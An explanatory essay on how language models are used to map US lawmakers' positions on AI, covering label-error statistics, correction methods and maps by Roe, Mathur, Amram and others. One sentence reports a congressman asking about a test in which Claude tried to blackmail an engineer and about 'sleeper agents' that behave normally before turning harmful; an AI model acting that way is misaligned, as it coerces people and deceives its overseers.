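### Right about parties, wrong about people

A high correlation can come entirely from the difference between parties. Suppose two parties of equal size have average scores of 20 and 80, and the members of each party typically differ from its average by 10 points. A model recognises each member's party and returns the party average plus a random number of the same typical size. It knows nothing about any individual beyond party membership, so within each party its scores have no correlation with the truth. Across all the officials, the correlation is

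30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.90

The 30 is each party's distance from the midpoint of 50, and the 10 is the spread within parties. A publisher who reported only the 0.90 would seem to have an excellent map. Comparing party averages would make the map look even better, because the random numbers cancel out and leave the averages almost exactly right. But the map would be useless for finding members who disagree with their party.

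The first check is to compute the correlation separately within each party. Le Mens and Gallego did this for the senators and found that the best models also tracked differences among Democrats and among Republicans, so their scores reflected more than party membership. The second check is to count how many individual labels are right.

### A rare view among 400 officials

Individual labels are least reliable for unusual views. Suppose a map covers 400 officials, and 20 of them want to pause work on the most advanced AI systems. A model correctly identifies 18 of the 20 (90%) and wrongly flags about 11 of the other 380 (3%). The published list has 29 names, and 11 of those people don't hold the view, even though the model is right about 387 of the 400 officials (97%).

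The same model does much better on a view that many officials hold, because there are fewer officials it can flag wrongly and more it can flag correctly.

| Officials who hold the view | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 186 | 6 | 3% |
| 80 | 82 | 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 29 | 11 | 39% |
| 5 | 16 | 12 | 72% |

For this reason, a publisher cannot apply an accuracy figure for one target to another. A person could read the quotations behind all 29 names in an afternoon and remove the 11 errors, but that would not find the two people the model missed, who are among the other 371.

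If the publisher needs only the total, arithmetic can correct it without identifying the wrong names:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here, (0.0725 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) is about 0.05, or 20 officials. This estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the rate were 2% or 4% instead of 3%, the estimate from the same list of 29 names would be 24 or 15 officials.

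### How label errors change conclusions

People use maps to compare groups, and label errors can make the differences between groups look larger or smaller than they are. Errors that are equally common in every group usually shrink a real difference. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a bill, and the model mislabels 15% of supporters and 15% of opponents in each group, the map will show 57% and 43%.

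If a model's error rates differ between groups, the groups can appear to differ when they don't. Suppose exactly half of each party's posts support a bill. The model mislabels 5% of party A's supportive posts and 15% of its opposing ones, and for party B the rates are reversed. The model labels 90% of each party's posts correctly, but its labels put support at 55% in party A and 45% in party B. With 5,000 posts from each party, this false gap would be highly significant in a standard statistical test.

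*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that if a model scores one group δ/2 too high and an equally large group δ/2 too low, its errors average zero across the two groups, but the estimated difference between them is off by δ.

When a study uses the scores as an explanatory variable, for example to test whether lawmakers who support AI rules receive fewer donations from AI companies, random errors in the scores usually make the link look weaker than it is. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose splitting the text into independent parts, computing a separate score from each, and using the scores to correct one another. This needs no new data, but it works only to the extent that the errors in the parts are unrelated. A phrase that the model misreads everywhere would still distort the estimate.

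In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how often label errors mislead researchers. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, including stance, ideology and manifesto content. They used five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might study, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. A difference counted as real if it was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce.

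| Labels from | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Found the reverse | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first results column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where the labels showed one. The overall rate weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, it misestimated the size by 41% on average.

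Even in a task where the weighted F1 was 0.96, the conclusions were wrong 16% of the time. Error rates differed much more between tasks than between good models. They were as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some tasks involving ideology or the framing of issues. Identifying stances on AI policy is probably closer to the ideology and framing tasks.

These error rates are too high to apply directly to a careful project in late 2026. The newest models in the study date from 2025. The study also counts an error when the result from human labels just reaches statistical significance and the result from the model's labels just misses it, although the two may be almost identical. Error rates approached 70% for results near the significance threshold. A second team of human labellers would also have disagreed with the first in some of these cases. But many errors occurred far from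 the threshold, and better models reduced the overall rate only slowly.

The study also shows how easily someone could produce a desired result on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A publisher can do the same unintentionally by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose map "looks right". Choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results prevents this, and reporting every combination tried lets others check. These practices are not yet normal. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published work, found wide variation in how researchers set up their models, often for no apparent reason.

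### Correcting totals with a hand-checked sample

A random sample that people label by hand can correct a total or a comparison even when the model is biased. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this method design-based supervised learning. The researcher labels every statement with a model, draws some at random for people to label, and computes a corrected value for each statement:

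corrected value = model label + (R ÷ π) × (human label − model label)

R is 1 if a person checked the statement and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the statement would be drawn for checking. A statement that nobody checked keeps the model's label. A checked statement also represents similar ones outside the sample, so dividing the model's error on it by π gives that error more weight. The full method replaces the model's label with a prediction from a program trained on the hand labels.

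Suppose a model labels 600 of 1,000 statements as supporting a bill, and a person checks 100 at random, so π is 0.1. The model had labelled 58 of those 100 as support. The person finds that 11 of the 58 are not support, and that 4 of the other 42 are.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Hand labels only | (58 − 11 + 4) ÷ 100 | 51% |
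| Model labels with correction | (600 + 10 × (4 − 11)) ÷ 1,000 | 53% |

The corrected estimate uses the hand labels to remove the model's bias. It also uses the model's labels to adjust for the sample having, by chance, slightly fewer apparent supporters (58%) than the whole archive (60%). Its margin of error is about 7.5 points, compared with about 10 points for the hand labels alone.

Egami and colleagues ran a simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals computed from the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. They also tested the correction on real data with 100 hand labels. On a set of texts about misinformation, an older model's labels were 78% accurate and put the share of misinformation 9 percentage points off. The correction removed nearly all of that bias, and the corrected intervals contained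 the true value 96% of the time.

The method works no matter how bad the model is, though a better model gives a more precise result. Every statement must have a known chance of being drawn for checking, so a researcher cannot check only the statements that look interesting. The chances may differ between statements. To study a rare view, a researcher could check half the statements that the model flagged and 5% of the rest, then multiply the errors by 2 in the first group and by 20 in the second. The hand labels must also be right, and the whole archive must be available when the researcher draws the sample.

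The correction cannot fix the label on an individual statement. In the example above, a statement that the model wrongly labelled as support gets a corrected value of 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and one of the four supportive statements that it missed gets +10. These values make sense only as part of a total. Egami and colleagues say their method isn't for classifying individual documents. A publisher could therefore use it to correct the claim "53% of these statements support the bill" but not the label beside a senator's name.

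Two studies differ on how much the model's labels add once there is a hand-labelled sample. Egami and colleagues found that the corrected estimates were usually somewhat closer to the truth than those from hand labels alone. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false differences down to about the intended 5%, but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels did. On average, they did best with 1,000 hand labels and no model, which still gave a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. The findings are compatible because Egami and colleagues measured distance from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted whether a result was statistically significant. An estimate with a wide margin of error that reflects its real uncertainty is significant less often.

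The correction is worth using in a project with thousands of statements, since the project needs hand labels for testing anyway. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label 5–10% of the texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the model's probability for each label instead of only the most likely label, which can make the corrected estimates more precise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for the calculations, including the dsl package for R and ppi_py for Python.

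### What a check of 100 labels can settle

Many projects check about 100 labels and report the accuracy. If 90 of 100 randomly drawn labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. On a map with one entry for each of the 535 members of Congress, that range corresponds to about 30 to 93 wrong entries.

| Labels checked | Right | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
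|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The first row matters when the publisher wants to compare parties. A check of 100 labels may include only 50 from each party, so even a ten-point gap in accuracy between the parties could be due to chance.

A project should check the final position printed beside each name. Checking only single statements will miss errors from the rule that combined them, such as an average that hides a change of mind. At five minutes per member, one person could check all of Congress on a single target in about 45 hours, so the project would not need to estimate the error rate from a sample.

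## Position maps of US lawmakers on AI

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe spent roughly $300 mapping what every member of Congress had said about AI, using two language models for most of the work. Roe published the result, *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026), on LessWrong, an online forum whose users pay close attention to AI risk. In June the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted about half of Congress by hand for NOTUS, a Washington news site, and asked the members whether she had placed them correctly. Mathur found a very wide party split, while Roe found none on the main question in Roe's map.

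### How Roe made the map

Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and returned quotations with notes. GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales. The first was how seriously the member takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Roe calls members who take it seriously "AGI-pilled". The second was concern about existential risks such as human extinction. The third was how far competition with China drives the member's views. Roe plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

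Roe explained in the comments below *What Washington Says About AGI* that each score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. If the model put a 70% chance on a score of 90 and a 30% chance on a score of 30, the member received 72. This keeps more information than taking the most likely score. But a reader of the plot cannot tell whether a 72 means that a member's statements are fairly strong or that the model split its probability between two very different readings.

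The China scale gives a 0 both to members who don't mention China when discussing AI and to members who think relations with China don't matter to AI. No model could fix this flaw in the scale. A score of 50 means China is one motive among several, and 100 means it is the only one. Roe remarked that the resulting plot had a strange distribution, and the double meaning of zero may be part of the reason.

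Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the plots. Among the rest, Roe drew three conclusions:

- Few members take AGI seriously, and those who do are not concentrated on either side of the ideological scale.
- Most of the members who worry most about existential risk are Democrats.
- Both parties talk about China, but the most conservative members are more likely to talk about nothing else.

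Roe warns in the post that the scores are noisy and that politicians change their minds, and admits that AI wrote much of the code. Roe published the code and a single data file with the quotations and Claude's notes for every member, so anyone can check an entry. Roe compared many of the quotations with their sources, found very few that were invented and at least one minor mistake, and judged a sample of GPT-4o's scores reasonable. This is better than most projects of this size manage, but the checks don't give an error rate, because Roe did not say how many quotations were checked and did not choose them at random.

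One commenter, who had recently started working in policy, warned that public statements differ from beliefs and votes, since a member can voice concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Another questioned a U-shaped pattern that Roe had mentioned in a footnote, in which moderates seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme. Congress has few moderates and few very worried members, so the U could appear even if ideology and worry were unrelated. The dots at the bottom of the plot are so crowded that the shortage of moderates is hard to see, while the dots at the top are sparse enough that the gap in the middle stands out. Roe agreed that the objection was reasonable and said the evidence for the U was not strong.

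### Twenty-one names and their quotations

Roe's post lists 21 members of Congress whom it describes as taking AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Each has a short label, and all but one have a quotation. Roe checked every quotation, so the wording is probably accurate, but that doesn't establish that the quotations support the labels.

The last column of the table shows whether the printed words suggest that AI could match or surpass people, escape their control or threaten humanity. "Safety" in the second column stands for Roe's term "safety-pilled", meaning worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

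| Member | Roe's label | What the printed words express | Takes AGI seriously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (I) | AGI, safety | The fear of AI running the world is less outrageous than people thought | Yes |
| Brad Sherman (D) | AGI, safety | A more intelligent species will arrive in our lifetime, as we did for the Neanderthals | Yes |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | AGI, safety | He is working on a bill to make AGI follow human values and laws | Yes |
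| Ted Lieu (D) | AGI, safety | AI will soon be a supersonic engine "with a personality", and could destroy the world | Yes |
| Don Beyer (D) | AGI, mostly safety | Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserves attention | Yes |
| Debbie Wasserman Schultz (D) | AGI, safety | Experts call AI an existential threat, and "we might want to listen" | Yes |
| Bill Foster (D) | AGI, safety | Evolution often produces deception, and AI may develop in a similar way | Yes |
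| Jill Tokuda (D) | AGI, safety, on little evidence | Could a loss of control create an independent AGI? | Yes, as a question |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | AGI, safety, focus on China | The country must invest in overseeing automated AI research | Yes |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | AGI, China only | The finish line of the AI race may be AGI | Yes |
| Chris Murphy (D) | AGI, some safety | Advanced AI could bring down democracies through its economic and spiritual effects | Partly |
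| Elissa Slotkin (D) | AGI, mostly China | AI raises some of the same questions as nuclear weapons | Partly |
| Bruce Westerman (R) | AGI, mostly the race | Humankind might have been better off without AI, but it is now a race | Partly |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | AGI, safety | The future is "here and now" and demands action | No |
| Josh Hawley (R) | AGI, safety | Americanism cannot coexist with the "transhumanist revolution" | No |
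| Mike Rounds (R) | AGI, some safety | Bad actors could use AI to create pandemics | No |
| Rick Crawford (R) | AGI, China only | The race with China is moving fast, and national security is at stake | No |
| Nancy Mace (R) | AGI, China only | Falling behind China would make all other risks seem tame | No |
| Brett Guthrie (R) | AGI, China only | Winning "the war for AI" matters as much as the dollar's reserve status | No |
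| Eric Burlison (R) | AGI, China only | AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies | No |
| Dan Crenshaw (R) | AGI, maybe safety | No quotation, only a 2023 podcast with the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky | No words to judge |

Ten of the 21 pass, three pass in part and seven fail. Another careful reader might classify two or three of them differently. Foster is the most borderline pass, because a program can deceive people without being generally intelligent.

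In some of the failures, the label seems right but the quotation is badly chosen. Blumenthal's quotation could be about almost any technology, and Hawley's is about transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits. Yet Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their joint AI bill. The case for Crawford's and Burlison's labels is weaker, because a person can think that the race with China is urgent, or that AI is the technology of the century, without expecting anything like AGI.

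Republicans also fail the test more often. Only two of the ten pass, compared with eight of the eleven Democrats and independents. Roe's list looks balanced between the parties because it includes six Republicans whose printed words are about China, misuse, transhumanism or the general importance of AI. If GPT-4o tended to treat urgent talk about the race with China as belief in AGI, that would help explain why Roe found no party split. This is only a possibility, because Roe's claim rests on the whole plot, not just the list.

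The scores also drew on more text than the post prints. Crawford's full entry in the data file may contain a remark about AGI that shows whether the label is right, so a "No" in the table means only that a reader of the post cannot confirm the label. But there is reason to suspect the top of any such ranking, because when scores are noisy, the highest ones tend to belong to members whose errors raised their scores. The list is also short, so even if GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 2% of the roughly 380 members it scored, seven or eight of the names would be mistakes.

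The second half of Roe's labels also has problems. Roe labels Slotkin as mostly worried about losing to China, but in her quotation she asks who should use AI and "under what rules", and doesn't mention China. Westerman's regret that people ever developed AI is one of the gloomiest remarks on the list, yet Roe labels him "not necessarily safety-pilled". Beyer's entry includes a second passage in which he mimics people in the industry who say that the danger is "not real" and that AGI is far off, then explains that he doesn't want such people to calm him down. A program that extracted only the first half of that passage would have wrongly classified him as a sceptic.

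The map may also have missed people. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran all spoke at a 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research, and the Florida Republican Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer and about "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally for months before turning harmful. Dunn's questions were at least as specific as Tokuda's, but he isn't on Roe's list. Questions at one hearing are thin evidence for either of them, but a consistent rule would probably include both or neither.

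Above all, the list measures awareness and concern, not support for a policy. Lieu has said that AI could literally destroy the world, but while co-chairing the House task force on AI in 2024, he told POLITICO that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). Beyer thought in early 2023 that it was too soon to regulate AI, according to an ABC News report carried by Good Morning America. A search that returned that interview without its date would be a poor guide to his current position.

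In the quotes Roe prints, only Krishnamoorthi and Moran name a measure they want. Krishnamoorthi went further at the hearing, saying that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A map of policy positions could include this as a position on release. But Roe's scale gives him much the same label as Wasserman Schultz, who said that Congress might want to listen to experts.

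### Sorting by hand and asking the members

Mathur collected public statements and AI bills from as many members of Congress as possible and classed each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Sponsoring a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI rules, usually put a member in the critical group. Arguing for deregulation usually put a member in the positive group. For example, the Republican senator Mike Lee wrote an article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

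She found enough material to sort 256 members, though her party counts of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive. These percentages cover only members with a record, a little under half of Congress.

The groups are coarse, as Mathur acknowledges. None of the Republicans she interviewed opposed all regulation, so "positive" includes people who favour some rules. Sanders has sponsored a moratorium on AI data centres, but he also posted a video with a caption saying that AI is "of course not" inherently bad.

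Unlike Roe, Mathur then emailed the members to ask whether they agreed with the groups she had put them in. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so fewer than one in five of those she had sorted gave her a substantive answer. She also received anxious calls, emails and texts from communications staff, mostly saying that "critical" oversimplified a nuanced view. She changed her groups in response, and the critical group lost about a dozen Democrats. This lowered the share of Democrats she classed as critical from roughly 68% to just under 60%.

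Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of the lawmakers Mathur reclassified. She had called him critical because he said at a roundtable earlier in the year that he feared that without proactive thinking about AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After her email, he sent a statement that AI was "unleashing tremendous innovation" but also brought challenges, including safety concerns and potentially huge effects on workers. She then changed his label to mixed.

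### A correction or a softer record

Min's reply can fairly count as a correction. His first remark was about what would happen if Congress failed to prepare, and someone who fears that can still be enthusiastic about the technology. Mathur had inferred his general attitude from one alarming sentence, and Min, who is best placed to know his own attitude, told her she was wrong. A map that ignores such replies would keep errors that its maker could easily fix.

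The pattern of replies suggests that random mistakes by Mathur don't fully explain the requests for changes. If they did, similar numbers of members should have asked to look more critical and less critical, but nearly all the requests went in the friendlier direction. About a dozen Democrats left the critical group, and the only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member moved from mixed to very positive. One Democrat objected to the label "positive".

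There are two possible explanations for that. Offices may have wanted a softer record. Mathur noticed "a clear discomfort among some Democrats" about looking fully anti-AI, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed her to the money AI companies were putting into the election. Her first reading may also have been too harsh on Democrats. She knew each member's party, and people who know a speaker's party tend to read borderline remarks as the party's line, as the Austrian coders did with immigration. A second reader who saw only the original statements, without names, could have shown how much each explanation contributes.

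Min's two statements make much the same claim, that AI brings serious challenges and Congress should get ahead of them. The second adds praise and is calmer in tone. Neither mentions a bill, a vote or a rule. His House website also carries a press article about lawmakers meeting AI experts, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, so his office does not seem to have been hiding the subject. Judging by the evidence Mathur prints, Min's tone changed but his position probably stayed the same. "Mixed" may be the better label, but the record should keep the roundtable remark alongside the reply.

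Map makers can use replies from lawmakers' offices without letting the offices edit their own entries. They should treat a reply as a new statement, recording its date and that it answered the map maker's question. If an office shows that a quotation is wrong, belongs to someone else or predates a vote, the map maker should correct the entry. If the office objects only to the tone, the map maker should show both statements and change the label only if the two together support the change. Entries for offices that don't reply need no mark of approval, since those offices haven't confirmed anything.

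The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Would you vote to require testing before release?" leaves less room for evasion than asking "Do you agree that you are critical of AI?", which invites an argument about the word "critical." Public First Action, an advocacy group with ties to several super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), took the more specific approach before the midterms. It sent candidates a questionnaire about their positions on transparency, child protection and effects on workers, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Candidates stated their own positions, so nobody had to infer them. But millions of dollars depended on pleasing the group or its rivals, and candidates knew what answers it hoped for. Their answers are good evidence of what they are willing to promise but weaker evidence of what they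 will do.

### Whether AI divides Congress by party

Roe and Mathur could both be right, since they measured different things. A Republican who expects AGI soon and wants America to build it first scores high on Roe's first scale and belongs in Mathur's positive group. A Democrat who worries about electricity bills and lost jobs, and has never thought about AGI, scores low on Roe's scale and belongs in Mathur's critical group. If many lawmakers fit these descriptions, Mathur's groups will show a wide party split that does not appear in Roe's plot.

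Mathur's evidence is also biased towards showing a party split. Bills tend to attract co-sponsors from the sponsor's own party, so a method that counts sponsorship will partly reproduce party membership. Roe's method would understate the split if GPT-4o scored Republicans as aware of AGI when they were talking about China.

Other measurements give different results. *Media Monitor* (2026), a daily digest of news reports, summarised *Newsweek*'s AI Policy Scorecard on 30 September. The scorecard placed 537 members on a scale from sceptic to booster, based on their votes, bills and statements. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (higher scores mean more support). On national security, which includes competition with China, the averages were closer, at 4.4 and 3.9 respectively. A few days later, *Media Monitor* reported that *Newsweek* saw partisan lines blurring. In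 the podcast *Making AI policy*, Grossmann discusses a study by Heonuk Ha of early AI bills in Congress, which found that Democrats were more active than Republicans and more positive in promoting AI.

| Map or study | What it measured | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Roe | Taking AGI seriously | None visible |
| Roe | Worry about existential risk | Most of the most worried are Democrats |
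| Roe | Focus on China | The most conservative members more often focus on nothing else |
| Mathur | General attitude to AI | Nearly 70% of Republicans positive, under 15% of Democrats |
| *Newsweek* | Data centres | Wide (3.64 and 1.97) |
| *Newsweek* | National security | Narrow (4.4 and 3.9) |
| Ha | Tone of AI bills | Democrats more positive |

The claim that AI is a partisan issue in Congress is meaningful only for a specific topic. It is true of data centres and false or doubtful of competition with China. Ha's finding appears to contradict Mathur's, probably because the two studies draw on different kinds of text. Members write many bills to fund or encourage something, while they often use interviews to complain.

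The dates of the maps matter too. Roe's map is from January and Mathur's from June, and by mid-September Solender was describing a "rare bipartisan moment" on AI. In November Daniel Castro argued, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), that two cross-party coalitions were possible. One would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain technology companies and slow AI down. The other would join pragmatists in both parties who want faster adoption. Castro's think tank favours the second, so his framing is not neutral, but party averages would be a poor guide to either coalition. The positions of individual lawmakers would matter more, and those are what the maps get wrong most easily.

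### Maps that came after

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) announced airiskrecord.org, the most useful successor to Roe's map, on 19 November. Claude graded each member's statements on existential risk, and Oz Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few. Amram counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with an A or B, meaning they have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gets a strong A for remarks such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader he is challenging, gets a B.

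Roe's January list had only seven senators. The two lists use different tests, so the sixfold increase doesn't show how much concern has spread. Amram counted lawmakers who had said something that takes catastrophe seriously, which is a lower bar than Roe's test of standing out for taking AGI seriously. Amram also compiled the list after the alarm in September and included newly elected members. Some of the increase is surely real, but nobody can say how much without grading the January and November statements by the same rule.

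Amram's site improves on Roe's design by recording each member's stated position on four safety topics as well as a grade for concern, which begins to separate worry from policy. Amram also plans to update it weekly, and a person has now looked at almost every Senate entry. The House entries have been checked less thoroughly, so the House figure of 120 is less reliable than the Senate figure of 42. The Senate check is also limited, because reviewers who see a grade before reading the evidence tend to accept it. Having reviewers grade thirty senators before they see Claude's grades would show how strong that tendency is.

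Amram also found a similar project, DConAI.org. Amram says it covers more subjects and charts support over time, but has had less human review. Amram has proposed merging the two projects, and Roe supports the idea. If they merged, researchers would lose a rare chance to compare two separately made maps of the same people.

OpenPolicy AI uses Claude only to classify whether a vote, bill or statement concerns AI, which direction a bill points in, and what claims the text makes. A fixed formula then calculates the score. Each score comes with a confidence level and can be traced to the source text, so a reader who doubts it can find the item responsible. This avoids the ambiguity of a single blended score such as 72. The choice of targets is weaker, because the site rates politicians on how well they match five principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and few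 politicians would openly oppose principles such as human-centred values and accountability.

Some maps are not meant for the public. In November, Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, relayed a *Washington Sun* report about Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had built largely with Claude. It processed 114,647 posts over about six weeks, mostly by House members and journalists, and tracked factions among the Democrats. Jeffries' office said he did not know about it and never used its material. The *Sun* learned of it only because the code was in a public repository. Lawmakers whom such a tool misreads can't object the way Min's office could, because they don't know they are on a map.

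By August 2024, America's Political Pulse's *Elected Official Monitoring* (2024) had already used AI models to process 1.5 million items from members of Congress over two years. It sorted them by type of rhetoric, such as policy discussion or personal attacks, but did not record the positions members took. The closest work outside the United States is the study of speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments, which also coded what speakers discussed but not their positions.

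A simple design can also mislead. The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) gave candidates a red, yellow or green light according to what their campaign websites said about AI, with red meaning that the site didn't mention it. Although the key includes this definition, a voter who glances at a red light beside a candidate's name will probably take it for opposition to AI safety. Roe avoids that confusion by leaving silent members off the plots, but this hides who they are.

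*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes lawmakers without labelling their positions. It tracks what they say they will investigate when Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Each entry gives the quote, the speaker, the date, a link and a line on what the remark is about, and readers can write in with anything missing. The tracker can still omit people or misquote them, but it cannot misclassify "the future is here and now" as a belief about AGI. Readers have to classify the statements themselves, which is easy for a dozen statements but impractical for 535 members on ten bills.

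## What mistaken maps can do to the AI governance debate

As of December 2026, members of Congress have concrete AI bills to support or oppose. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three bills on frontier AI. This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Celeste Maloy is its only Republican backer. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, and many of its new members have no voting record in Congress.

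Existing maps are already going out of date. In June the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. In July both backed the first FRONTIER Act, which aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The entry "supports the FRONTIER Act" can now refer to two different positions. "Trahan supports overriding state laws" was a fair summary in June but is probably wrong now.

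Votes seldom settle such questions. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Nobody appears to have measured how a mistaken position map affects lawmakers or laws, so the evidence on harm comes mostly from related cases.

### Advocates and donors approach the wrong people

An advocacy group that wants a licensing law can visit only so many offices, and it may be tempted to choose them using a map of officials' positions. If the map wrongly lists an official as a supporter, the group wastes a meeting and usually learns of the mistake within minutes. If it wrongly lists a supporter as an opponent, the group never calls, and nobody discovers the error. Users will mostly notice the less harmful mistakes, so they may trust the map too much.

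Donors get even less feedback. *Transformer*'s reporting suggests that AI campaign spending in 2028 will far exceed what groups spent in the midterms. A donor who backs a candidate because of a label finds out whether it was right only if the candidate wins and then votes on the issue, which may never happen.

Advocates' choice of whom to contact can also change what officials believe. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. They suggest this is partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators. If safety advocates visit only the members a map labels friendly, the others will hear mainly from AI companies, and members wrongly labeled unfriendly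 could become unfriendly, though that last step is conjecture.

Even an accurate map of views doesn't show who can move a bill. In June the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to the committee Brett Guthrie chairs for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Roe's map labelled Guthrie as interested in AGI only because of China, so a safety group that ranked members by concern would have put him near the bottom. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also predicts that the proposed House select committee on AI will have trouble winning over Democrats whose own committees already oversee AI, and their statements about the technology would not reveal this.

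### An exaggerated party split

The earlier sections describe how party cues and clustered errors can make a map show a split between Democrats and Republicans where little or none exists. A Democrat drafting a bill who sees such a map may not look for a Republican co-sponsor, and a Republican who agrees with her may keep quiet because he thinks he is alone.

Some experimental evidence suggests that exaggerating political divisions widens them, though it concerns the public rather than officials. In *Self-Fulfilling Misperceptions of Public Polarization* (2014), Douglas Ahler found that Californians overestimated how extreme both liberals and conservatives were. In a second study, people who learned the true averages then gave opinions 8–13% more moderate. Members of Congress know their colleagues much better than voters know each other, so a mistaken map probably affects them less.

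The choice of targets can exaggerate a split even when every label is right. James Snyder showed this for interest-group scorecards in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992). Suppose members are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on an issue, and a group scores them on ten votes that all divide the chamber between 45 and 55. Everyone below 45 gets the lowest score and everyone above 55 the highest, so 90% of members look like extremists. A map of AI positions built on data centres and federal override would exaggerate the split in the same way if members divided most evenly on those questions.

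AI politics in 2026 often crossed party lines. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support Trahan's June draft, and Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself". A map that attributed the statement to the party would have shown a party position that did not exist. Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI firm. Donald Trump then said he would discuss federal stakes with the companies, while the Republican Josh Hawley rejected government ownership but was open to taxing AI companies to pay for the fund. In September, Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Thune.

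Voters can also differ from their representatives. *Newsweek*'s scorecard showed a wide party gap among lawmakers on data centres, but in a Gallup poll in March, reported by the Miami Herald, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building one in their area. A Republican office that inferred its voters' views from its party's average position on the map would badly misjudge them.

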